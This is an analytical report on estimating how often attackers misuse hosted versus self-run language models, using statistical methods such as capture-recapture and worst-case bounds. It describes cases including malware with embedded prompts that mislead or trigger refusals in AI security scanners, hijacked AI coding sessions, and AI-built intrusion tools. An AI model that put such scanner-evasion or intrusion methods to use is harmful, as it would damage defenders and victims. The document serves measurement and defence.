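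These clues are evidence of AI use but not of deployment mode, since a local model can write long explanatory notes too. Google said that it did not believe Gemini had produced the exploit. It did not explain why, but it can search Gemini's records. It can't search other companies' records, so even when it rules out Gemini, the attacker could have used another hosted model, an open-weight model on a rented server, or one on their own computer. If attackers delete stylistic clues such as explanatory notes, or newer models leave fewer of them, recorded AI use will fall even if actual use does not.

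### Searching for keys and prompts

Researchers can also search collections of suspicious files without waiting for a victim to report an attack. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, has a very large collection because people upload files for many security programs to check. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search of a year of VirusTotal data for access keys in the formats that AI companies use. The search found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were not malicious and had only leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so 7,000 is not a count of AI-enabled malware.

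A search for API keys favours hosted models because only a service with accounts needs to issue keys. Ollama normally requires none, so a program that contacts a model on the attacker's own server may have no key to find. The search can detect hosted open-weight models if it includes the host's key format. According to Security Affairs, the researchers chose this approach because most attackers use commercial AI services. That may be true, but the results can't confirm it, because attackers who used local models had little chance of appearing in them.

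SentinelOne's researchers also searched for prompts written into programs and used a language model to judge which were malicious. They found MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and is possibly the oldest known malware that uses a language model. Searching for prompts should be less biased against detecting local models, because a program needs instructions for the model wherever the model runs.

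Combining prompt and key searches finds more malware but can make a comparison between deployment modes less accurate. Suppose a collection contains 40 malicious programs that call hosted models and 40 that call local ones. A prompt search finds 70% of each, or 28 and 28, which preserves the true one-to-one ratio. A key search finds 90% of the hosted programs and none of the local ones. If the two searches miss programs independently, together they find 97% of the hosted programs, or about 39, but still only 28 of the local ones. An analyst should use both searches to warn as many victims as possible, but count only the prompt search's results when comparing deployment modes.

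Searches for prompts can also produce false positives. FRUITSHELL, which Google listed in November 2025 alongside the malware in the table, contains prompts meant to mislead AI security tools that examine the file, but it doesn't use a model to carry out its work. SiliconANGLE describes other malware containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI scanner would refuse to read the file and miss the harmful code. Counting these programs as misuse of a model by the attacker would be a mistake, because they attack AI tools.

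Network traffic can mislead in a similar way. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found malware that disguised its communications as requests to a language model. Akamai also mentions SesameOp, a program that used OpenAI's API to receive commands. An investigator who saw only the traffic might record both as misuse of a hosted model, although the attackers were mainly using AI services as cover. Such errors are likely to inflate the hosted count, because traffic to a well-known service makes better cover than traffic to an unknown machine.

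### Stolen computers and stolen accounts

The clearest real attack using a self-run model was discovered on computers that belonged to someone else. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508, an alleged Chinese espionage group that targets academic, medical and military research, is suspected of installing open-weight models in cloud systems it had broken into. This kept its prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial APIs. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the activity to the group without describing it as suspected.

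ITPro calls this a "local model", but the deployment is closer to an open-weight model on a rented server that the victim pays for. The distinction affects who could notice the misuse. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, explains that detection depended more heavily on the victim's own security controls, and advises research organisations to trace unexplained use of computing power to a known project. The cloud company might also notice the extra use. If the group had run the same model on its own hardware, neither the victim nor the cloud company would have had any unexplained use to trace.

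Victims can also discover this kind of theft through their bills. In April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful machines at a victim's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thefts of model access that left victims with cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. When attackers pay for their own hardware, no victim receives a bill, so known cases of self-run models probably overrepresent those run on stolen machines.

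When an attacker takes over a victim's AI tools, the provider's records attribute the activity to the victim, as they do when a key is stolen. The QUIETVAULT malware used AI tools already installed on the infected computer to look for passwords and keys. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, investigated a case at a software company in which an intruder hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and malware then spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories. The provider's log would presumably have shown requests from a legitimate customer, so the traces on the victim's side were better evidence.

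### What attackers leave on their own servers

Attackers' machines can hold prompts, code and stolen data, and are among the few places where a local model leaves as much evidence as a hosted one. Researchers usually gain access to these machines because the attacker made a mistake.

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Israeli company Gambit Security had found a hacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material. The hacker had used Claude to help break into Mexican government systems and had taken about 150 gigabytes of data. Anthropic said that it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. That statement does not show whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Gambit did. The hacker had also turned to ChatGPT, and OpenAI said that it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its models had refused them.

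In January 2026, the Israeli security company Check Point found evidence of AI use in the development of VoidLink, a sophisticated program for attacking Linux cloud servers. Check Point had at first taken it for the work of a well-resourced team. The developer's mistakes then exposed planning documents and source code, from which Check Point concluded that one person had probably built most of it with TRAE SOLO, an AI coding assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. The program had grown to about 88,000 lines. Check Point learned of the AI use from the exposed files, not from ByteDance. The files did not fully establish how the model was deployed, because Trae has offered models from several developers.

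VoidLink shows that AI's role in building a program may not be visible in the finished code. Without the exposed files, an incident database would have recorded it as conventional malware from a skilled team. If most developers who work this way keep their files private, the number of known AI-built programs depends mainly on how often attackers carelessly expose theirs.

In a more recent case, Otto reports that Google found a system it called exploit_agent, which used both hosted frontier models and local ones to find and exploit software flaws without human help. A configuration file showed where to enter API keys, and victim data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name the group, but comments in the code were in Russian.

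An analyst forced to choose one mode for exploit_agent would probably choose hosted, because the keys can be traced to companies that may have records. The local models would then go uncounted. Recording the case under both modes avoids this, but the totals for each mode then add up to more than the number of operations. A separate "mixed" category is clearer, at least while such cases are few.

The timing of this discovery is also a reason to treat negative findings with caution. In September 2026, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Ten weeks later it reported one. Attackers may have started using them in between, or Google may only then have found the evidence. Although the September statement accurately described what Google had seen, it would have been a poor estimate of what existed.

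Other servers have provided less evidence about which model was used. CyberInsider describes an exposed server running a platform called "Recon", which organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services. Its folders contained instructions for AI agents and files associated with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. OpenClaw can work with hosted or local models, so the files don't show which kind the operators used. The AI credentials show that the operators had obtained access to hosted models, but not that they used it to run Recon.

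Prompt logs on attackers' computers could provide more direct evidence. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The analysis concerns cloud-based AI, so it can't show how many attackers preferred local models. Talos could estimate this if it also checked the machines for local-model programs such as Ollama and published how many had each kind of tool. The estimate would still apply only to attackers whose machines Talos could see.

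### Decoys as sentinel clinics

Decoy systems, or honeypots, have no legitimate users, so almost every attempt to log in to one is suspicious. They resemble sentinel clinics, which health authorities select to test patients in the same way all year. These few clinics miss most flu cases, but they can show when flu is rising because their method stays constant.

Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, built a decoy to detect AI agents that try to break into computers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov reported 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible AI agents over about three months. The decoy gave visitors unexpected instructions, which an ordinary attack script ignores but a person or a language model may follow. The researchers then timed the replies, because a model can often read an instruction and answer in less than 1.5 seconds, while a person needs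 longer.

MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that attempts had exceeded 11 million and that only two of the eight suspects had passed both tests. The other six followed the instructions but replied too slowly, so they could have been people or slow agents.

The 11 million figure counts attempts, and a simple script can make thousands of them in a day, so AI agents made up a larger share of attackers than eight in 11 million. If the average attacker made 10,000 attempts, there were about 1,100 attackers, and eight agents would be 0.7% of them. The data are also old, and agents have become far more capable since early 2025, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as an estimate for late 2026.

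The test for agents may detect a different share of them in each deployment mode. A large model on a home computer often takes longer to reply than the same model in a data centre, so a strict time limit could miss more local agents. Suppose the decoy attracts 100 agents on hosted models and 100 on local ones, and the test detects 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. It records 80 agents. If 50 of the hosted agents then switch to local models, it records 30 from each group, or 60 in all. The recorded total would fall by a quarter although the number of agents had not changed.

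Hosted models can also be slow, especially if they reason at length before replying. Researchers can check for this by attacking their own decoy with agents built on known hosted and local models and measuring how many of each the test detects. They would have to repeat this as models change. A sentinel clinic faces the same problem when a new virus strain makes its test less sensitive.

Confirming that an attacker is an AI agent doesn't show how its model is deployed. The decoy records an internet address, which could belong to a rented server that either passes requests to a hosted model or runs a model itself. Asking the agent which model it uses is unreliable, since models sometimes misidentify themselves. A decoy also records only attackers who happen to try it, and spies targeting a particular hospital or ministry have no reason to do so.

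The decoy servers that Lenhard ran in 2026 imitated open model servers and attracted people looking for AI to use. This kind of decoy can record prompts, which Palisade's could not. But its visitors are people looking for someone else's machine, and people with a working model at home don't need to do that.

### What criminals discuss and sell

Forum discussions can show how criminals choose their tools, including tools that leave no trace at a provider. In *What Hackers Talk About When They Talk About AI* (2026), Dupont, Whelan and Paquette analysed more than 160 conversations from cybercrime forums over seven months. Members were curious about both legitimate AI tools and tools built for crime, and some described attempts to misuse legitimate tools or develop criminal ones. They also doubted how well AI worked and worried about its effect on their business and their ability to avoid being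 caught.

The last concern matters most for comparing deployment modes, because offenders who fear a provider's logs have a reason to run a model themselves. But the researchers selected conversations about AI, so the study can't show what share of criminals use AI. Forum members may also boast, repeat rumours or keep quiet about methods that work.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also follows English- and Russian-language forums. In November 2025, it found that sellers there advertised almost every notable AI tool as helping with phishing. The advertising reflects what sellers thought would attract buyers and doesn't measure how buyers used the tools. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's September 2026 research found attackers using both commercial and open-weight models to look for software flaws and develop malware, but the article gives no proportions.

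Prices and sales are a better guide to demand than conversation, but they too are biased towards hosted models. Google describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys, and tools that create accounts in bulk or combine many accounts behind one connection. This trade is strong evidence that criminals want hosted models. Open-weight models are free to download, so there is little reason to sell unmodified copies. Estimates based on black-market sales would therefore miss most of the demand for local models, except where sellers had modified a model or offered to run it.

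John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is a sensible assumption for defenders. If it is even roughly true, noting that an attacker used AI would soon do little to distinguish one case from another. Investigators would learn more from recording the model and the deployment mode.

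### Recording the wrong deployment mode

Criminals' descriptions of their own tools can be false. Sellers advertised Xanthorox, a toolkit for producing malware and phishing messages, as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the toolkit relied on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, connected through open-source software. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. The sellers had good reason to lie, since buyers who worry about an outside provider's logs will prefer a service advertised as self-hosted.

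Anyone who relied on the advertisement would have recorded Xanthorox as a local deployment. Technical evidence can lead to the same mistake. Google's May 2026 report describes attackers running their own relay servers, which pass requests on to Gemini, Claude or OpenAI models through a pool of accounts. An investigator who found malware contacting such a relay would see an address controlled by the attacker and might conclude that the model was running there. An investigator could also mistake a local model for a hosted one, because some coding tools made by AI companies can send requests to a model on the user's own machine.

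Epidemiologists call this misclassification, and it distorts estimates most when one group is much larger than the other. In the hypothetical example near the start, the record contained 300 of the 1,000 hosted cases and two of the 200 local ones. The table shows how that record changes when analysts assign some cases to the wrong mode.

| Error | Recorded as hosted | Recorded as local | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
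| None | 300 | 2 | 150 |
| 1% of hosted cases recorded as local | 297 | 5 | 59 |
| 5% of hosted cases recorded as local | 285 | 17 | 17 |
| Half of local cases recorded as hosted | 301 | 1 | 301 |

Misclassifying only 1% of hosted cases as local more than doubles the local count and cuts the ratio of hosted to local cases from 150 to 59. An error of 5% cuts it to 17, which is closer to the true ratio of five, and an error of 16% would produce the correct ratio by accident. These errors don't make the record more accurate in any useful sense. At 5%, 15 of the 17 "local" cases involve hosted models, so anyone who studied them to learn how criminals use local models would mostly be studying the use of hosted ones.

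The local group is so small that analysts can correct much of this with little effort by checking every case in it. In the row with the 5% error, they would examine 17 cases instead of 302. Finding local cases among the hosted ones is much harder, since the last row has only one among 301.

It is also easier to confirm that a criminal toolkit uses a hosted model than that it uses a local one. Google could expose Xanthorox's use of Gemini because it runs Gemini and could find the accounts. If the toolkit had used only a local model, Google would have found no accounts, but this would not have proved the sellers honest, since they could have been using another company's model. Confirming a local case usually requires access to the machine, through a police seizure or a mistake by its owner. Google's conclusion that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones such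 as Gemini may well be right, but a criminal who had succeeded would have been much harder for Google to find.

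## Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Provider logs, recovered malware, exposed servers and criminal forums all miss cases. When two of these sources contain some of the same cases, a method called capture–recapture uses the size of the overlap to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals, and researchers have used it to count injecting drug users and people killed in wars. Unlike the multiplier method, it doesn't need a survey to find out what share of cases people report.

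*Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) explains the idea with a fish pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 100 contains 20 marked fish, or one in five. If the second catch is typical of the pond, the first catch was about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

### Two lists of break-ins

Imagine that an AI provider and an incident-response firm, which investigates break-ins for the victims, each list the break-ins in one year where attackers used the provider's model. The provider has 60 cases, the firm has 40, and 12 are on both lists. The provider has therefore found 12 of the firm's 40 cases, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all such break-ins, its 60 cases imply a total of 200. With n₁ cases on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both:

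estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different break-ins between them, so about 112 are on neither.

This formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and gives none at all when the overlap is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version reduces the problem:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

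standard error = √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))] ≈ 38

The 95% interval is wide, from about 118 to 265, because it depends on only 12 shared cases. With no shared cases, Chapman's formula would give 2,500, but that number would reflect little more than the lengths of the lists. The examples below use the simpler formula.

### When the overlap misleads

The method assumes a closed population, meaning that both lists draw on the same set of cases. If the provider's list ends in June and the firm's runs to December, a break-in that began in August can appear only on the firm's. The firm must also know which of its cases involved the provider's model. If it can't tell which model the attackers used and includes all 100 of its investigations, the formula gives 60 × 100 / 12 = 500, although many of the 100 may have had nothing to do with the provider.

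Analysts must also match cases correctly across the lists, which is difficult because the provider knows an account and its prompts, while the firm knows a piece of malware and an internet address. If analysts overlook four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. If they wrongly match three extra pairs, it falls to 160.

The lists must also be independent, so that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other, and tips break this rule. Suppose the true total is 200 and the firm tells the provider about eight break-ins the provider had missed. The provider's list grows to 68 and the overlap to 20, so better cooperation lowers the estimate by about a third, to 68 × 40 / 20 = 136. Tips are common in this field, and one led Anthropic to the man writing pro-Russian radio scripts in the Central African Republic.

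Lists that catch different kinds of case cause the opposite error. Suppose 100 of the 200 break-ins are noisy and 100 are stealthy. The provider finds 50 noisy ones and 10 stealthy ones, while the firm finds 5 and 35. The lists are as long as before, but if they are independent within each group, the expected overlap is only 2.5 noisy cases and 3.5 stealthy ones. The estimate is 60 × 40 / 6 = 400, twice the true number. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a set of questions and answers from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), describes a similar problem, in which victims known to a charity rarely appear on the state's list but often appear on a church's.

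If analysts can tell noisy cases from stealthy ones, they can estimate each group separately. That gives 50 × 5 / 2.5 = 100 noisy break-ins and 10 × 35 / 3.5 = 100 stealthy ones, both correct. But each estimate then depends on two or three shared cases.

Both lists may favour the same cases, because a careless attacker is easier for everyone to catch. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) gives an example in which people's chances of detection vary, but each person has the same chance of appearing on either list. The two lists together contain a fifth of the population, and the formula gives only five-ninths of the true total.

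### Why a provider's list cannot reveal local misuse

Every case must also have some chance of being on each list. A break-in that relied only on a model running on the attacker's own computer cannot appear on a provider's list. Suppose there were 200 of these local break-ins as well as the 200 hosted ones, and the firm's list included both kinds. The provider's list would still have 60 cases, and the overlap would still be 12.

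| Share of local break-ins the firm finds | Cases on the firm's list | Overlap | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, the same as for hosted ones | 80 | 12 | 400 | 400 |
| 2% | 44 | 12 | 220 | 400 |
| None | 40 | 12 | 200 | 400 |

The overlap is the same in every row because it contains only hosted cases. The estimate is right only if the firm finds local break-ins as easily as hosted ones. An analyst who assumes this is assuming that the observability bias the estimate was supposed to correct does not exist.

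Two lists that share no cases are also hard to interpret. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) gives three possible reasons: no case could appear on both lists, a case on one is less likely to be on the other, or both lists are short and no match happened to occur. If a provider's list shares no cases with a police list of seized home computers, it may only be because the owners never used the provider's service, so the lack of overlap is not evidence of a vast unseen population.

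To estimate local misuse, analysts would need two lists that can both contain it.

| Pair of lists | Local misuse that could be on both | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline reports and police seizures | Abuse images made at home and then shared | Police may seize a computer because of the hotline's report |
| Forensic investigations and attackers' seized or exposed machines | Break-ins using code that a local model helped to write | The code on the victim's side may not show that AI was involved |
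| Forensic investigations and market monitoring | Malware built with local models and sold to others | Attackers who keep their tools private never reach the market |
| Police seizures and market monitoring | Offenders who trade custom models or criminal tools | Both lists favour people who take risks with strangers |

Exposed machines can supply details that the other lists lack, as they did in the Gambit and Check Point cases, but there are few such machines. None of these pairs of lists covers someone who makes images at home and never shares them, unless the police find that person in another way.

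Hotline reports and police seizures are probably the most promising pair of lists, because a seized computer can show which deployment mode the offender used and investigators can match image files exactly. Suppose police seize computers from 80 people who made abuse images with local models and 60 who used hosted services, and the hotline had already found images from 20 of the local users and 30 of the hosted users. The hotline's detection probability would then be 25% for local users and 50% for hosted users, at least among people like those the police catch.

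This comparison would estimate the ratio of detection probabilities directly, even if the hotline can't tell how an image was made. But police and hotlines would have to record who learned of each case first. If the police found ten of the 20 local matches only through the hotline, those ten should be excluded from both the matches and the total. The hotline's detection probability for local offenders would then be 10 out of 70, or 14%.

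### Using three or more lists

A third list can reveal some kinds of dependence between the other two. Return to the 200 hosted break-ins, with the eight tips that inflated the overlap, and add a police list that contains a quarter of the cases in every group. The expected counts are:

| Lists that contain the case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Provider only | 36 |
| Firm only | 15 |
| Police only | 28 |
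| Provider and firm | 15 |
| Provider and police | 12 |
| Firm and police | 5 |
| All three | 5 |
| None | Unknown |

Analysts usually fit a log-linear model to such a table. It describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. For cases on the provider's and firm's lists but not the police list:

log(expected count) = μ + provider term + firm term + provider–firm term

The provider and firm terms reflect how many cases each finds. The provider–firm term is positive if cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the lists are independent. Only the term μ applies to cases on no list, so the estimated number of unseen cases is e^μ.

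With three lists and a term for every pair, the answer has a simple form. Multiply the counts for cases on exactly one list by the count for cases on all three, and divide by the counts for cases on exactly two:

unseen cases = (36 × 15 × 28 × 5) / (15 × 12 × 5) = 84

The three lists contain 116 different cases, and adding the 84 that appear on none of them gives a total of 200. The model has corrected for the tips that reduced the two-list estimate to 136.

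But it also assumes that the link between the provider's and firm's lists is equally strong among cases the police know about and cases they don't. Statisticians call this the absence of a three-way interaction. Suppose that, at a joint meeting, the police learn of five of the 15 cases that only the provider and firm had known about. There are now ten cases on all three lists and ten on only the provider's and firm's lists, and the estimate of unseen cases triples to 252. The model still fits all seven counts perfectly, so its fit doesn't reveal the error.

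With more lists, analysts can test some of these links, but not all. In *Discussion of The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption*, the statistician John Whitehead agrees with the paper he is discussing that "no estimation is possible without making a non-testable assumption".

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated gaps in three logs of an AI agent's actions. The model's 95% intervals contained the true number of actions in about 95% of trials when records went missing independently. That share fell to about 19%, or 25% in another set of trials, when losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs did not cover. Yet the intervals were barely wider, and the output contained no warning.

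### The estimate of modern slavery in the United Kingdom

The closest precedent in crime statistics concerns victims of forced labour, sexual exploitation and similar crimes. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, analysed records of potential victims from 2013. The records came from local authorities, non-governmental organisations, police forces, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies and the public. Silverman combined the police and National Crime Agency lists, which left five lists. Together they contained 2,744 different people, of whom only 221 were on more than one list.

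Silverman started with a model in which the lists were independent, then added terms for pairs of lists one at a time as long as they improved the fit. The final model included six of the ten possible pairs and gave an estimate of 11,313 potential victims, with a 95% interval of 9,918 to 13,046. The rounded range of 10,000 to 13,000 became part of the government strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

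The terms for pairs of lists were plausible. People on a local authority's list were more likely to be on the charities' and police lists, perhaps because these agencies refer cases to one another. People whom the public had reported were less likely to be on most other lists, and Silverman suggested that those reports often lacked detail. If so, some of the apparent negative link may have come from failures to match records.

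Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected that Silverman's interval did not account for uncertainty in choosing which pairs of lists to include. They simulated 10,000 datasets with terms for all ten pairs and 8,432 unseen victims. Silverman's procedure estimated 12,193 unseen victims on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. The intervals from a model that always kept all ten pairs contained it 94.4% of the time.

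They also reanalysed the real data in several ways:

| Model | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Silverman's six pairs | 11,313 | 9,918 to 13,046 |
| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Nine pairs and two three-way interactions | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |
| All ten pairs and all ten three-way interactions | 3,392 | 2,751 to 64,373 |

The last model worked only after the researchers replaced some of the zero counts with 0.1, so its estimate is weak evidence of the true number. The estimate of 5,552 is more troubling, because its interval does not overlap with Silverman's. In *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), the critics compared the two models on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity. One favoured the lower estimate and the other favoured Silverman's.

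In *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, Silverman (2020) answered the first objection by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of pairs, on resampled data. This widened the interval to between 9,300 and 14,300. Silverman also rejected simulations based on the model with every three-way interaction, because that model implied only a few hundred unseen victims in 2013, which is implausible given how many were found in later years. This is a good argument against the estimate of 3,392 but a weaker one against 5,552, which implies about 2,800 unseen victims.

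Nobody knows the true number, so Binette and Steorts tested such methods on smaller groups whose size is known. For example, 94 people were on the local authorities' list, and 40 of them were also on at least one other list. The researchers hid the other 54 and tried to recover the total of 94 from the overlaps among the remaining lists. They ran 11 such tests on British, Dutch and Australian data. In the 10 tests with overlaps, the four methods' estimates were typically between 16% and 41% too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in 60% to 90% of tests.

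Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, but acknowledge that the tests may not represent the real problem. The tests include only people already known to some agency, so they leave out the people who are hardest to find.

In March 2020, the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 estimate, citing changes in the data and problems with the model. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommends returning to the method, which it considers the cheapest and least biased for estimating modern slavery as a whole. However, the Home Office now merges multiple referrals of the same person into one record without keeping their separate sources. This avoids double counting but removes the overlaps between sources that the method needs.

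Even with 221 overlaps, analysts could not settle whether the total was nearer 5,500 or 11,300. AI companies' threat reports only occasionally link a case to another company's, so an estimate based on published cases would be much less certain.

### Would shared case identifiers help?

Shared identifiers could make the method usable for some hosted misuse if companies also record how they found each case. An identifier might be a scrambled version of an email address, payment card or malware file, which lets two companies find a match without exchanging the original. In Theodoro's tests, exact identifiers produced intervals that contained the true number about 95% of the time, compared with 89% and 40% in two settings that matched records by what an action did.

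Comparing two providers' lists of banned operations would still give the wrong total, because an operation that used only one company's model can't be on the other's list. Suppose 1,000 operations use only provider A, 1,000 use only provider B and 200 use both. Each provider independently catches 30% of the operations on its own service, so each list has 360 cases, and 18 cases are on both. The formula gives 360 × 360 / 18 = 7,200 operations, but there are only 2,200.

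B would get a better estimate by searching its account records for all 360 of A's cases, including those B had never banned. It would find that 60 of them had used its service and that it had already caught 18 of those 60. B's detection probability is therefore 30%, so its own 360 cases imply 1,200 operations on its service, which is correct.

This works only if operations that use both services are as easy for B to catch as those that use B alone. Careful attackers will use different email addresses and cards for each company, so the search will tend to find the careless ones. B would then overestimate its detection probability and underestimate how many operations it had missed. B also can't search records it has deleted, or recognise a thief from an identifier that belongs to the owner of a stolen key.

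Sharing cases also makes the lists less independent. Whitehead and colleagues warn that agencies that regularly compared their lists would start to collaborate, which would undermine the method. AI providers shouldn't delay warnings about an attack to protect an estimate, but they could record when they first detected each operation and whether a tip led them to it, and leave out cases that came from tips when calculating the overlap. They should also keep each source separate when they merge duplicate cases, which the Home Office failed to do.

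A provider could avoid many of these problems by creating the second list itself. The UK's 2011 census did this with a follow-up survey to estimate how many people it had missed. A provider could apply the independent review described earlier to randomly chosen accounts. The second list then wouldn't depend on tips or on how carefully an attacker hides from the usual detectors, though reviewers may still miss the same well-disguised fraud that those detectors miss.

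## How far the evidence allows deployment modes to be compared

A provider could estimate what share of misuse its detectors catch by having reviewers read a random sample of accounts. Nobody can do the same for local use, so analysts who compare hosted and local use know the local detection probability only within wide limits. They can still work out which conclusions hold across that range and which depend on the true value.

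### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a method for such problems, beginning in the late 1980s. The analyst fills in the missing data twice, once with the values that give the lowest possible answer and once with those that give the highest, instead of using a single best guess. The truth must lie between the two results. The analyst then adds assumptions one at a time, so readers can see how much each one narrows the range.

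In the earlier hypothetical example, observers recorded 300 misusers among 1,000,000 hosted users and two among 200,000 local users, so the recorded hosted rate was 30 times the local one. The true rates were equal, but observers noticed 30% of hosted misuse and only 1% of local misuse. An analyst who didn't know these percentages could set the following bounds on the ratio of the true hosted rate to the true local rate. The third and later rows keep the second row's assumptions.

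| Assumption | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the counts | 0.0003 | 100,000 |
| Observers notice at least 10% of hosted misuse and 0.1% of local misuse | 0.03 | 300 |
| Hosted misuse is at least as easy to notice as local misuse | 0.03 | 30 |
| Hosted misuse is between 1 and 50 times as easy to notice | 0.6 | 30 |
| Hosted misuse is between 1 and 20 times as easy to notice | 1.5 | 30 |

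The first row is almost useless, because it allows for all unrecorded users in one mode misusing the model and none in the other doing so. The third row is more helpful. If hosted misuse is at least as easy to notice as misuse in the other mode, the true ratio can't exceed the recorded one.

Only the last row shows one mode with a higher rate than the other, and that result is wrong. Hosted misuse in the example is 30 times as easy to notice, so an analyst who assumes it is at most 20 times as easy will conclude that hosted users have a higher misuse rate when the two rates are the same. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

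### When the ranking reverses

Rearranging the basic equation shows exactly how large the difference in detection must be to overturn a ranking:

true ratio = recorded ratio / [d(H) / d(L)]

Hosted use has the higher true misuse rate when d(H) / d(L), the ratio of detection probabilities, is smaller than the recorded ratio of hosted to local misuse. Local use has the higher rate when d(H) / d(L) is larger, so the recorded ratio is the reversal threshold.

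To judge whether recorded misuse rates rank hosted and local deployment correctly, an analyst doesn't need to know either detection probability, only whether the hosted one exceeds the local one by a larger factor than the recorded rates do. If the recorded hosted rate were three times the local one, the ranking would probably be wrong, because providers' access to logs must make them more than three times as likely to detect most kinds of misuse. If it were a million times the local one, the ranking would probably be right, but most real comparisons fall between these two cases.

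### A hacking comparison

For the hosted side of a cyber example, Mengesha and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 data breach report for the 793 "threat actors" that Anthropic had identified as breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. These probably overlap heavily with the 832 banned hacking accounts described earlier, so some people may be counted in both figures.

Google's reports from roughly the same period include no real attack built around a purely local model. A count of zero can't go into a ratio, so the example uses one case, with a range that allows for chance and for cases that analysts assigned to the wrong mode. An upper end of four is reasonable, because an expected count of four would give a count of zero only about 2% of the time.

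| Input | Range | Midpoint | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers recorded on Claude | 793 | 793 | Measured |
| People using Claude that year | 20 to 80 million | 40 million | Assumed |
| Share of Claude's hackers on Anthropic's list | 5% to 50% | 16% | Assumed |
| Expected local cases on record | 0.25 to 4 | 1 | Bounded above by the record of zero; lower end assumed |
| People running local language models | 720,000 to 18 million | 3.6 million | Assumed, starting from measured downloads |
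| Share of local hackers on record as such | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% | Assumed |

Each midpoint is the geometric mean of the top and bottom of its range. At the midpoints, the recorded rate is about 20 per million on Claude and 0.28 per million for local models, a ratio of 71. The ranking therefore reverses if the share of hackers who are recorded is more than 71 times as high on Claude as for local models. If Anthropic's list contains 16% of Claude's hackers, this happens when observers record fewer than about one in 450 local hackers.

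Epidemiologists handle this kind of uncertainty with quantitative bias analysis. A computer draws one value for each input from its range, calculates the true ratio those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw can also move a few cases from one mode to the other to allow for misclassification. The analyst reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Mengesha and colleagues use the same approach for trends, and treat each quantity as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

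With ranges of that shape, the formula that combined the uncertainties about local users gives the same answer as a very large number of draws:

combined factor = e^√[(ln 2)² + (ln √10)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 10)²] ≈ 30

The terms follow the order of the table and show how far each range extends from its midpoint (for example, 80 million is twice 40 million). The midpoint of the true ratio is 71 divided by a detection ratio of 158, or 0.45. Dividing and multiplying this by 30 gives a range from 0.015 to 14, so hackers could be 14 times as common among Claude users as among local users, or less than a fiftieth as common.

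Local users have the higher rate in about two-thirds of the draws. This figure depends almost entirely on guesses, so it does not mean there is a 67% chance that local models attract more hackers. If the analyst had assumed that observers record between 0.1% and 10% of local hackers, Claude users would have had the higher rate in about four-fifths of the draws.

Comparing the total number of hackers instead of the rate would remove the need to know how many people use each mode. But the ratio of totals would still range from about 0.27 to 93, so this would not settle the ranking either.

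### An imagery comparison

Hosted data are better for abusive imagery because the Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of Grok's public images, which removes most of the uncertainty about hosted detection. For local deployment, the comparison uses the Internet Watch Foundation's count of still images for 2025. Judging by the foundation's forum research, most of these images probably came from models that offenders ran themselves.

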